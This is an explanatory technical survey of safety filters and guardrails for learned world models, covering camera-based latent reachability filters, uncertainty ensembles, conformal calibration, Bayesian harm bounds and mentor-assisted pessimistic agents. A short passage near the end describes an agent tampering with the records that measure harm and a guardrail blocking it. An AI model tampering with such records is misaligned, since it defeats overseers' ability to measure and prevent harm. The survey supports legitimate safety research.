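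A world model can simulate 30,000 episodes with little compute, but the disaster will occur in them at the right rate only if the model has learned that rate. Engineers can produce examples of the disaster by starting simulated episodes in dangerous situations. Suppose the robot gets into a certain situation once in 1,000 episodes, and one in ten of those episodes ends in the disaster. About 30 simulated episodes that start in that situation will probably include at least one disaster, and a few hundred give a fair estimate of the one-in-ten chance. To use that estimate in a tail constraint, the engineers must multiply it by the one-in-1,000 chance of getting into the situation. They have to get that chance from records of normal operation, because the staged episodes can't provide it. Someone must also have recognised the situation as dangerous before the engineers could stage it.

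## Safety filters for robots that see through cameras

SafeDreamer and its successors build the cost limit into the planner or policy that does the task. A safety filter is a separate component that lets any policy, or a person steering the robot remotely, do the task, and replaces an action only when failure would otherwise become unavoidable. Engineers traditionally compute such filters from equations of motion, mostly to prevent collisions. But nobody can write down the equations for an open bag of sweets that a robot arm is lifting. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore computes a filter inside a world model learned from camera images.

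### The point of no return

Reachability analysis distinguishes two sets of situations. The failure set contains those in which the sweets are already on the table. The unsafe set also contains those in which the sweets will end up there whatever the robot does, such as the moment after someone yanks up the closed end of the bag.

A value function marks the border of the unsafe set. Leaving out a discount factor that helps with training, it satisfies

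$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a}V(z')\Big\}$$

Here $z$ is the latent state and $z'$ is the state that the world model predicts after action $a$. The safety margin $\ell(z)$ comes from a classifier trained on images that people labelled as safe or failed, and is negative for a failure. $V(z)$ is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on, so failure is inevitable when $V(z)$ is negative.

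Suppose the bag lies on the table with a margin of 0.9. A slow lift leads to a state with a value of 0.8. A yank leaves the bag swinging, with a margin of 0.6 because nothing has spilled yet. Every action from there ends in a spill with a margin of −1, so the value of the swinging bag is min(0.6, −1) = −1. The value of the bag on the table is min(0.9, max(0.8, −1)) = 0.8. A classifier that judged only the next image would allow the yank, but the filter blocks it.

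This works like the winning region for the water tank, except that the model is learned and the solution is approximate. A latent state has hundreds of numbers or more, which makes a table of values for every state impractical, so a reinforcement learning algorithm estimates $V$ from imagined rollouts. The same training produces the backup policy, which chooses the action with the highest value. When the robot runs, the filter predicts the state that follows the proposed action. If that state's value is above a small threshold, the robot executes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

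For the bag, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs of random movements, 150 careful lifts and 150 spills, and labelled the visible spills by hand. Nobody had to demonstrate how to save a bag that was about to spill. The filter stopped a human operator from pulling the closed end up sharply, slowed sideways swings, and didn't interfere when the operator held the bag by its open end. They also tested it on a policy that had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. Without the filter, this policy often spilled about 85% of the contents. With it, some runs still spilled, but only one lost 5% or more.

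In simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a block standing between two others. It knocked over one of the other blocks in 36% of 50 runs without the filter and in 20% with it. The safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues, trained on the same world model, failed in 28% or 22% of runs depending on its threshold, but at the stricter threshold it left 70% of runs unfinished.

A failure rate of 20% is still high. Nakamura and colleagues point out that even a perfectly solved value function provides assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. They illustrated this with a toy car whose training data contained no right turns. The filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. This error made the filter too cautious, but gaps in the data can also make a filter too optimistic.

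### UNISafe and disagreement between predictions

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with another toy car. The training data for its world model contained no run that entered a certain forbidden area. When an imagined rollout drove the car into that area, the next predicted image showed the car in a safe place elsewhere. A value function trained on such rollouts rates the forbidden area as harmless.

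Their system, UNISafe, adds an ensemble of small networks, five for the robot arm, each of which predicts the next latent state as a mean and a spread. The networks start from different random parameters. Where there are plenty of data, training pulls their predictions together, but where there are none, the predictions tend to differ. UNISafe measures the difference as

$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat f_k\Big)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(\hat f_k)$$

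where $\hat f_k$ is the prediction of network $k$, $K$ is the number of networks, and $H$ is an entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If all five networks predict the same wide distribution, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero. In that case, the outcome is hard to predict but familiar. If each network confidently predicts something different, the pooled distribution is much wider than the individual ones, and $u$ is large.

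UNISafe then replaces the safety margin with

$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\}$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. When $u$ exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$, the margin becomes negative, and the value function treats the unfamiliar transition as a failure. Because the value function looks ahead, the filter also keeps the robot out of situations that would force it into unfamiliar territory later.

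Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ for the simulated arm using 100 recorded runs held out of training. In about 95% of similar runs, at least 95% of the steps should stay below this threshold. This limits the false alarm rate on familiar steps, but doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar steps the filter will catch, since nobody has a representative sample of those.

If even the backup action leads to high disagreement, the robot halts so a person can take over. In a demonstration with the block-tower game Jenga, changing the colour of one block didn't trigger a halt, but a drastic change to the scene did.

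The main simulated task was to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block stayed on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues tested the filter on two policies, one trained by reinforcement learning and one that imitated safe demonstrations. They also made the task harder by varying the size, weight and friction of the blocks.

| Policy and task | Failures, no filter | Failures, filter without uncertainty term | Failures, UNISafe | Unfinished, UNISafe |
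|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, normal | 41% | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| Imitation, normal | 44% | 51% | 15% | 28% |
| Reinforcement learning, hard | 52% | 49% | 22% | 14% |
| Imitation, hard | 58% | 62% | 31% | 31% |

The uncertainty term reduced failures in every case. Without it, the filter appeared to make the imitation policy slightly worse than no filter. But with the reinforcement learning policy on the normal task, UNISafe overrode 38% of the steps, compared with 7% for the filter without the term, and left more runs unfinished. A variant that didn't separate unfamiliar outcomes from noisy ones had a failure rate of 18%, slightly lower than UNISafe's, but left 28% of the runs unfinished.

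In one experiment, a real Franka arm had to remove a block from a Jenga tower. The training data consisted of 720 runs, including 90 failures. To test the filters, the researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. With the ordinary filter, the tower still fell in 82% of the replays, even though the researchers had raised the filter's threshold to make it more cautious. With UNISafe, it fell in 8%. UNISafe overrode only 19% of the actions, so it did not achieve this by blocking everything.

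The uncertainty term helps most when the data contain few failures. In another test with a toy car, the researchers added different numbers of random runs to 1,000 expert runs that never entered the unsafe set. With no random runs, the ordinary filter distinguished safe from unsafe states no better than chance, while UNISafe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe states) of 84%. With 500 or more random runs, both filters reached 97%.

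### Comparing the prediction with the next image

An ensemble can reveal an error only if its networks make different errors. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) constructed a case where the networks make similar errors. A simulated car learns to avoid obstacles on normal ground, then enters a slippery zone where it moves 1.5 times as fast. The networks' predictions still agree closely, presumably because the car's position and heading are familiar, so UNISafe's disagreement score stays below its threshold until the car crashes.

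Cao and Bansal's filter uses the next camera image to check the last prediction. At each step, the encoder infers the current latent state $z_t$ from the image, and the filter measures how far it is from the predicted state $\hat z_t$:

$$e_t=\lVert z_t-\hat z_t\rVert$$

From the errors so far, the filter sets a radius $q$ around its next prediction. It then searches within that radius for the latent state with the lowest safety value:

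$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{\lVert z-\hat z_{t+1}\rVert\le q}V(z)$$

Suppose the predicted next state has a value of 0.40, the backup policy takes over when the value drops to 0.15, and the value can fall by at most 0.2 per unit of distance. With a radius of 0.5, the lowest possible value is 0.30, and the robot proceeds. If larger prediction errors widen the radius to 1.5, the lowest possible value is 0.10, and the backup policy takes over, although the prediction hasn't changed.

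The radius follows a rule called adaptive conformal inference. The designer chooses the share $\alpha$ of steps in which the error may exceed the radius. The filter uses a working value $\alpha_t$ and corrects it after every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

The term $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the error exceeds the radius and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal used $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$. If the error exceeds the radius when $\alpha_t$ is 0.20, $\alpha_t$ falls to 0.16, so the next radius covers about 84% of past errors instead of 80%. Each time the error stays within the radius, $\alpha_t$ rises by 0.01. It therefore has no net change over five steps if the error exceeds the radius in one of them.

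A cap on the radius, set from earlier runs, keeps the search away from latent states that don't correspond to any physical situation. The radius starts at this cap, so the filter is most cautious when it has few observations.

Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the capped radius. With their simulation settings, this happens in at most 47% of the steps in a 100-step run, with a probability of at least 95%. The bound approaches 30% for much longer runs. It is loose and applies to prediction errors, not accidents. An accident can still happen in a step where the error exceeds the radius. Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

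In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle. The car crashed when it used UNISafe, the original latent filter, or ACoFi, a 2026 filter that raises its threshold when the value function is inconsistent with its own training target. ACoFi's signal stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone because the value function and its target came from the same inaccurate model.

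The researchers also simulated a Franka arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Under normal conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others. They then made the world model less accurate by changing the time step it assumed or by delaying its camera images. Their filter still had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had the fewest failures because it intervened so often that the robot frequently stalled.

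A 480-run test on a physical arm compared four filters on recorded attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When someone jerked the tomato out of the pan, the original filter and ACoFi prevented few of the failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many. With images delayed by ten steps, or two thirds of a second, the best of the other three filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. Because the arm replayed recorded movements, the test couldn't show whether UNISafe would also have stalled.

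The method reacts only after a prediction has gone wrong. A robot that slips slightly on the wet landing would widen its radius and might stop in time, but the correction comes too late if the first slip takes it over the edge.

### What the encoder leaves out

UNISafe and the filter by Cao and Bansal both compare latent states, so neither can help if the encoder has discarded information needed to judge safety. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) starts from the fact that a latent filter's decision depends only on the latent state and the proposed action. If the encoder maps a safe and an unsafe situation to the same latent state, the filter must treat an action the same way in both, so it will be wrong in one of them however well it was trained.

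Latent states are long lists of decimals, so two recordings almost never have exactly the same one. Mootz and colleagues therefore sort similar latent states and actions into cells and consider filters that make one decision per cell. They define the overlap as the share of safe recorded actions whose cell also contains a hazardous one. Here is an example with 100 safe actions:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazardous actions |
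|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 20 | 8 |

Cells B and C contain hazards as well as safe actions, so the overlap is 50 out of 100, or 50%.

By the theorem, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of the safe actions if it is to accept none of the recorded hazards. Cell B contains two hazards, so the filter must refuse the whole cell, including its 30 safe actions. It must refuse cell C for the same reason, along with 20 more safe actions. The filter must therefore refuse at least 50 safe actions, and one that refuses only B and C achieves this minimum. The same argument holds for any number of cells.

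The overlap depends on cell size. If the cells were small enough to hold one recording each, the overlap would be zero for every encoder. A trained classifier can also classify recordings in the same cell differently. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same cell size, but it doesn't limit how accurate a real filter can be.

Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal and there is a randomly placed block. The ball's position and speed come from its own sensors, but the block appears only in the camera images. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

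One design trains a classifier on the latent state of an unchanged world model. Another trains the world model itself to also predict the safety labels. A third keeps the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder only for safety. The researchers set each filter's threshold to miss about 2% of hazards. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other.

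| | Unchanged world model | World model trained with safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards missed, all | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards missed, caused by the block | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |

The unchanged world model's encoder received images of the block but kept almost no information about it. It was trained to predict its own next latent state and to recover the actions, not to reconstruct the image. (Huang and colleagues had a related problem when they removed image reconstruction from SafeDreamer.) Adding the safety labels to this training helped little, although weighting them more heavily might have helped more.

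Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision. The filter with a separate encoder reduced collisions to 7% of episodes, and the planner still reached 72% of the goals. The other two filters reduced collisions further, to 4% and 1%, but the planner reached only 39% and 32% of the goals. The separate encoder therefore offered the best compromise between avoiding collisions and reaching goals. These results come from one maze and one world model.

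In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) construct an extreme example of lost information, in which the physical state becomes arbitrarily unsafe even though the latent model is exact and the latent safety signals always indicate safety. Cao and Bansal's prediction error would stay at zero because the model predicts every latent state correctly. The paper also gives a condition under which a guarantee computed on latent states holds for the physical system. The hidden part of the system must settle down by itself, and the filter must keep two safety margins, one for errors in the latent model and one for how much safety varies between states that the encoder can't tell apart.

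### Hazards the camera cannot see

A second encoder can recover only what the images contain. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies two cooking hazards that an ordinary camera shows poorly or too late.

In one experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72 °C. A filter with both colour and infrared cameras lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while a filter with only a colour camera failed to do so in 17 of 20. On average, the colour-only filter took over before the wax was too hot, but its backup policy usually left the pan where it was. Its world model had wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating.

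Kim and colleagues corrected this without adding a sensor to the finished robot. During training, the world model received only colour images but had to predict the infrared images as well. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The extra training had taught the model what lifting the pan does, but the colour images still contained little information about the wax's temperature, so the filter intervened earlier and at less consistent temperatures than the one with an infrared camera.

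In the other experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera shows a spill once it happens, but not whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once.

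The researchers lowered the alarm threshold without changing the model. They used the 50 spills to choose a threshold at which each filter should miss about 12% of spills. This was a predicted spill probability of 24% for the filter with touch and 2% for the camera-only filter. After this calibration, both filters allowed a spill in 14% of new attempts with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, when pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed 60% of the pours, while the camera-only filter allowed 18%.

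### How many recorded hazards a guarantee needs

The method behind these thresholds is conformal calibration. An engineer runs the filter on $n$ recorded hazards that played no part in its training and notes the danger score that each one receives. If the next hazard is of the same kind, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. The engineer sets the threshold at the $k$-th lowest recorded score, and the filter refuses every action that scores at least that much. It then misses the next hazard only if that hazard is among the $k$ lowest of all $n+1$, so

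$$P(\text{miss})\le\frac{k}{n+1}$$

The smallest possible $k$ is 1. To guarantee a miss rate of at most $\delta$, the engineer therefore needs

$$n\ge\frac{1}{\delta}-1$$

recorded hazards. A miss rate of 1% requires at least 99, and a miss rate of 0.1% requires 999. The 50 spills in the rice experiment could not have supported a bound below about 2%. The proof makes no assumption about the quality of the filter, so a poor one can have the same guarantee as a good one. It will usually refuse more safe actions.

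The bound holds on average over all the sets of hazards the engineer might have collected. With 99 hazards, the threshold is the lowest score, which can be higher or lower by luck. There is a 37% chance that the filter misses more than 1% of hazards, and a 5% chance that it misses more than 3%.

The bound also applies only to hazardous actions. If one proposed action in 1,000 is hazardous and the filter misses 1% of those, about one proposal in 100,000 gets through and causes harm. This assumes that the backup policy works whenever the filter triggers it. Braking always worked in the maze simulations that Mootz and colleagues checked, but the backup policy for the wax usually didn't lift the pan.

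A stricter bound means that the filter refuses more safe actions. In the maze experiment, the shares were:

| Permitted miss rate | Unchanged world model | World model trained with safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 19.5% | 19.6% | 11.4% |
| 1% | 40.2% | 42.7% | 20.5% |
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 64.3% | 28.0% |

The choice of encoder makes almost no difference at a permitted miss rate of 20%, but at 0.2%, the filter built on the unchanged world model blocks two thirds of safe actions.

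These filters depend on new hazards resembling the recorded ones. In the maze tests, the filter on the unchanged world model met its 2% target for missed hazards because it detected most collisions with walls, but it missed 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block. In a maze where blocks caused most of the collisions, it would miss far more than 2%, even with a correctly calculated threshold.

Using the filter can also change which hazards occur. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filter on random actions, so the bound doesn't strictly cover the actions a planner proposes. Cao and Bansal note a similar problem with their bound, since the calibration runs may not include the recovery movements the filter triggers. In the stairwell example, 999 recorded falls on a dry floor would provide no bound for falls on a wet one.

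## Acting on the worst plausible model

A thousand falls on a dry landing fit the theory that the landing is always slightly risky as well as they fit the theory that it becomes far more dangerous when wet. A single learned model represents only one of these theories. Bengio and colleagues propose keeping many, weighting them by the evidence, and blocking an action if any theory that remains plausible gives it too high a probability of harm. Unlike a probabilistic shield, this method doesn't require the true transition probabilities. It doesn't require a hand-written safety rule either, but it does need data about harm.

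The paper explains the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. In a majority vote, the others can outvote that member. If the committee instead refuses every action that any member considers too dangerous, it refuses everything that the member who is right would refuse. Real theories differ in plausibility, so the method also needs a rule for deciding which ones to include.

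### Three theories about a folder

Imagine an agent that tidies a computer and proposes to delete a folder. It has three theories about the contents:

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: temporary files that the system recreates | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| B: old files that someone might still need | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| C: working files, often without a backup | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

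The weights are posterior probabilities, which Bayes' rule calculates from the data $D$:

$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau)\prod_{z \in D} P_\tau(z)$$

Here $P(\tau)$ is the prior, the weight of theory $\tau$ before any data, and $P_\tau(z)$ is the probability of observation $z$ under $\tau$. The sign $\propto$ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

The average probability of harm, weighted by plausibility, is about 0.005, the sum of the last column. Under the 0.02 limit used for the robot at the stairwell, the agent may delete the folder. But if C is true, the deletion does harm half the time, so the cautious maximum over all three theories is 0.5, which blocks the deletion. If the weights are right, about 99 in 100 such refusals are unnecessary.

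Bengio and colleagues decide which theories count with a cut-off $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. They sort the theories by weight and keep the $n$-th one if

$$w_n \ge \alpha\,(w_1 + \dots + w_n)$$

Theory A always passes. B passes if $\alpha$ is at most 0.09/0.99, or about 0.091, and C passes if $\alpha$ is at most 0.01.

| Cut-off $\alpha$ | Theories that count | Highest probability of harm | Delete the folder? |
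|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A | 0 | yes |
| 0.05 | A, B | 0.001 | yes |
| 0.005 | A, B, C | 0.5 | no |

Evidence can also change the decision. An observation ten times as probable under C as under the other two would raise C's weight to 0.092. The average harm would then be about 0.046, so averaging would also block the deletion, and so would the cautious rule with $\alpha = 0.05$.

### Two bounds on the true probability of harm

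The paper's simpler bound is for independent data, where each observation comes from the same distribution whatever came before. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory, and let $x$ be the situation together with the proposed action. After $t$ observations, theory $\tau$ gives harm a probability of $h_t(\tau, x)$. Let $\tilde\tau$ be the theory with the largest product of weight and harm, which in the example is C. With probability 1, there is some number $N$ such that for every $t \ge N$

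$$h_t(\tau^*, x) \le h_t(\tilde\tau, x)$$

The proof first shows that, with enough independent data, the true theory $\tau^*$ outweighs every other, provided that it had some weight from the start, that the theories all differ, and that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. After that point, $\tilde\tau$ can't have more weight than $\tau^*$. But the product of weight and probability of harm is at least as large for $\tilde\tau$ as for $\tau^*$, so the probability of harm under $\tilde\tau$ must be at least as high.

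If C is false, its weight shrinks as evidence comes in. Once the weight falls below about 0.00018, B has the larger product, and the estimate drops from 0.5 to 0.001. But the theorem doesn't give the value of $N$, so the designer can't tell when the protection begins.

An agent's data are rarely independent, because its own actions affect what it sees. An agent that never opens the folder may never learn which theory is right. For this case the paper proves a different bound. If $\alpha < \delta\,P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every time $t$ and for every situation and action $x$,

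$$h_t(\tau^*, x) \le \max_{\tau \in I_t^\alpha} h_t(\tau, x)$$

Here $I_t^\alpha$ is the set of theories that pass the cut-off at time $t$, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails.

The proof relies on the fact that the reciprocal of the true theory's weight never increases on average. For example, if a coin is fair and the agent gives equal weight to the true theory and to a rival that predicts 90% heads, the reciprocal starts at 2. Heads raises it to 2.8 and tails lowers it to 1.2, which average to 2. Bengio and colleagues compare the reciprocal to a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The price of such a stock has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value, because otherwise an investor could buy, wait for that price and expect a profit. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's weight never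 falls below $\delta$ times its prior, which is above $\alpha$, and the theory stays in the set.

The condition on $\alpha$ can require a very small value. If the weights in the folder example are priors and C is true, a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. A cut-off of 0.01 includes C at first, but one misleading observation could exclude it. Since the designer doesn't know which theory is true, $\alpha$ must be small enough for the least probable theory that the guarantee should cover. With a million equally probable theories, it must be below 0.00000005.

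A weaker bound, which needs no cut-off, divides the largest product of weight and harm by $\delta\,P(\tau^*)$. Here that gives 0.005/0.0005 = 10, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit, a standard toy problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, with unknown payouts. Each of the ten arms had a visible list of ten features, each 0 or 1, and a single hidden list of ten 0s and 1s determined which features paid. An arm's average reward was the number of its features that paid, and every pull added random noise. The agent started with equal weight on $2^{10}$ = 1,024 theories, one for each possible hidden list.

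If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The threshold was about the best arm's average reward, so the most attractive arms were also the most dangerous. An episode lasted at most 25 pulls. The agent favoured arms with a high expected reward but chose partly at random, and a guardrail removed every arm whose estimated probability of explosion exceeded a limit. If the guardrail removed all ten arms, the episode ended. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

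| Basis of the harm estimate | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True theory (a benchmark that cheats) | near zero at strict limits, many at a limit of 0.1 | generally higher than with averaging at looser limits |
| Average over all theories | none at strict limits, frequent at looser ones | generally below the benchmark at looser limits |
| Worst theory above the cut-off, $\alpha$ near 1 | frequent | higher, until early deaths reduce it |
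| Worst theory above the cut-off, $\alpha$ near 0 | few | low, because the guardrail refuses almost every arm |
| Theory with the largest product | few | low |

Even the benchmark fails at a limit of 0.1, because the chance of an explosion over 25 pulls is 93% when each pull has a 10% risk. With intermediate values of $\alpha$, the cautious rule performed about as well as averaging, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

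That is a weak result for the cautious rule, but the test conditions were ideal for averaging. The experimenters drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent started with, so its weights were exactly right. Caution should help most when the starting weights are wrong, which this experiment didn't test.

The researchers also let an agent pull arms at random, without a guardrail or explosions, and checked how often the cautious estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. At larger values of $\alpha$, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees, though the theorem guarantees nothing here once $\alpha$ exceeds 1/1,024. But for arms with a true risk of 50%, the estimate at large $\alpha$ was usually too low. The good overall rate came from less dangerous arms, where an underestimate matters less.

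### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

A guardrail that refuses everything leaves the agent with nothing to do. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that can hand such decisions to a mentor. (Michael Cohen is also an author of the Bayesian harm bound.) Their agent collects world models in order of weight until together they hold more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case:

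$$\pi_t = \arg\max_\pi \ \min_{\nu \in M_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

$M_t^\beta$ is the collected set, and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ if world model $\nu$ is true. In the folder example, the set excludes C when $\beta$ is 0.95 and includes it when $\beta$ is 0.995.

To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one world model and one mentor model at random, according to their weights, and estimates how much reward the mentor would earn. If this estimate exceeds the agent's worst case by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's worst case is zero, the lowest possible reward.

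Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much as the mentor, and that the chance of asking falls to zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. The probability that the agent ever causes such an event $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the starting weight of the true world model. To explain $c_E$, the proof imagines a twin of the true model that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, no evidence can separate the two, so the ratio of their weights stays at its starting value, $c_E$. If $\beta$ is high enough, the collected set always includes the twin. Any plan that causes $E$ then has a worst case of zero, so the agent picks another plan or asks the mentor.

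Nobody has to define the catastrophe for this to work, because every event simple enough for the agent's models to detect has such a twin. But the agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. With $w(\mu) = 0.01$ and $c_E = 0.001$, keeping the probability below 5% requires a $\beta$ of 0.9999995. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first lowers the required $\beta$, because the evidence raises the weight of the true model. If that weight reached 0.5, a $\beta$ of 0.999975 would be enough.

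Some plausible models predict bad outcomes even from harmless new events, so a very pessimistic agent tends to leave new things to the mentor. Pessimism also doesn't stop the agent from repeating an event that the mentor has already caused. The agent doesn't simply copy the mentor, though. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

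### Asking for help without Bayesian weights

Plaut and colleagues object that Bayesian methods need a prior that contains the true world model, or an approximation of it, and an environment simple enough to compute the posterior. Their algorithm for avoiding catastrophe queries a mentor in unfamiliar situations and doesn't model the world. It keeps a weighted set of candidate policies that might be the mentor's and lowers the weights of those that conflict with the mentor's advice. At each step it samples a policy according to these weights. It queries the mentor if the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action the sampled policy would take. It also queries the mentor at random now and then to keep the weights accurate.

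The paper's impossibility result shows why the mentor's policy has to follow a learnable pattern. If the possible situations are divided into 10,000 sections and the safe action in each is unrelated to the others, an agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps has no advice for at least 9,000 sections and has to guess there. With the similarity constant $L$ set to 1, each wrong guess adds an average risk of only 0.0025%, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, which leaves it almost no chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

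Where the policy is learnable, the bounds get worse as the number of dimensions $n$ grows, as in the 2025 result. Up to constants and logarithms, the agent asks questions on about a $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$ fraction of $T$ steps, and its extra risk compared with the mentor is about $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$. Over a million steps, that means questions on 10% of steps and an extra risk of 1% with one dimension, and 72% and 52% with ten. Plaut and colleagues' 2025 extension to reward needs no separate method, because any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in this general sense also earns nearly the mentor's reward.

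| | What must hold | Who helps | What the proof gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | The truth is among the theories, and each theory gives a probability of harm | nobody | A limit on the true risk of each permitted action |
| Cohen and Hutter | The true world and the mentor's policy are among the models, and real rewards stay above a small positive minimum | a mentor | Probably no unprecedented event by the agent's own choice |
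| Plaut and colleagues | The mentor's policy belongs to a known, learnable class, and advice carries over between similar situations | a mentor | Total extra risk that shrinks towards zero |

### If none of the theories is true

Bengio and colleagues use a coin to show what can happen when none of the agent's theories is true. The coin is fair, but the agent considers only two theories, such as a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance of heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The weights on the theories swing back and forth forever, at times coming close to certainty for either one. If the data are independent and one theory is closer to the truth than any other, the weights do settle on that theory. But a theory can predict ordinary observations well and still be wrong about harm.

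A forum post, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that the need for a true theory makes the guarantee circular. Checking that the set contains a theory that is right about everything relevant to harm amounts to checking that the world model is adequate, which is the problem the bound was meant to solve. This is a fair criticism of the theorem as a guarantee. In practice, a block can be correct without a true theory in the set, because any plausible theory that predicts enough harm will trigger it, although the theorem can't guarantee that the set contains such a theory.

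Cohen and Hutter avoid the problem by suggesting a set that contains essentially every world model a computer program could express, which is large enough to make the assumption harmless. However, nobody can compute the weights for such a set. Adding theories therefore makes the assumption safer, but each addition also makes the calculation harder and creates more grounds for refusal under the cautious rule.

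Theories can also differ in what they count as harm. One may count harm that happens, and another harm that the system records. As long as recording works, both fit any data equally well, so with a small enough cut-off the cautious set probably contains both. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. A guardrail that averages over the theories might not block it if most of the weight is on the theory about records.

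### When every action looks dangerous

A large set of theories will probably include a simple one that fits all the data and still predicts disaster from a harmless action. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, and the result appears in the bandit at small values of $\alpha$. They suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's design. A mentor requires the human labour that the guardrail was supposed to save, at least until the agent has learned enough.

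Refusing isn't always safe either. In the bandit, an agent with no permitted arms stops, but a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the log-odds of harm from acting with those from abstaining. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If acting has a risk of 0.005 and abstaining 0.001, the difference is about 1.6, or roughly five times the odds. A rise from one in a million to five in a million also gives a difference of about 1.6, so limiting this measure alone can make an agent refuse an action whose risk is tiny.

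### From exact weights to a trained predictor

The bandit's ten unknown features gave 1,024 theories, few enough to calculate every weight exactly. Thirty features would give about a billion theories, and a hundred would give about $10^{30}$. The cautious rule also has to find the worst theory above the cut-off each time the agent proposes an action, which is much harder than approximating the weights alone, according to the 2024 paper. As a practical substitute, camera-based safety filters use an ensemble of a few networks instead of every plausible theory.

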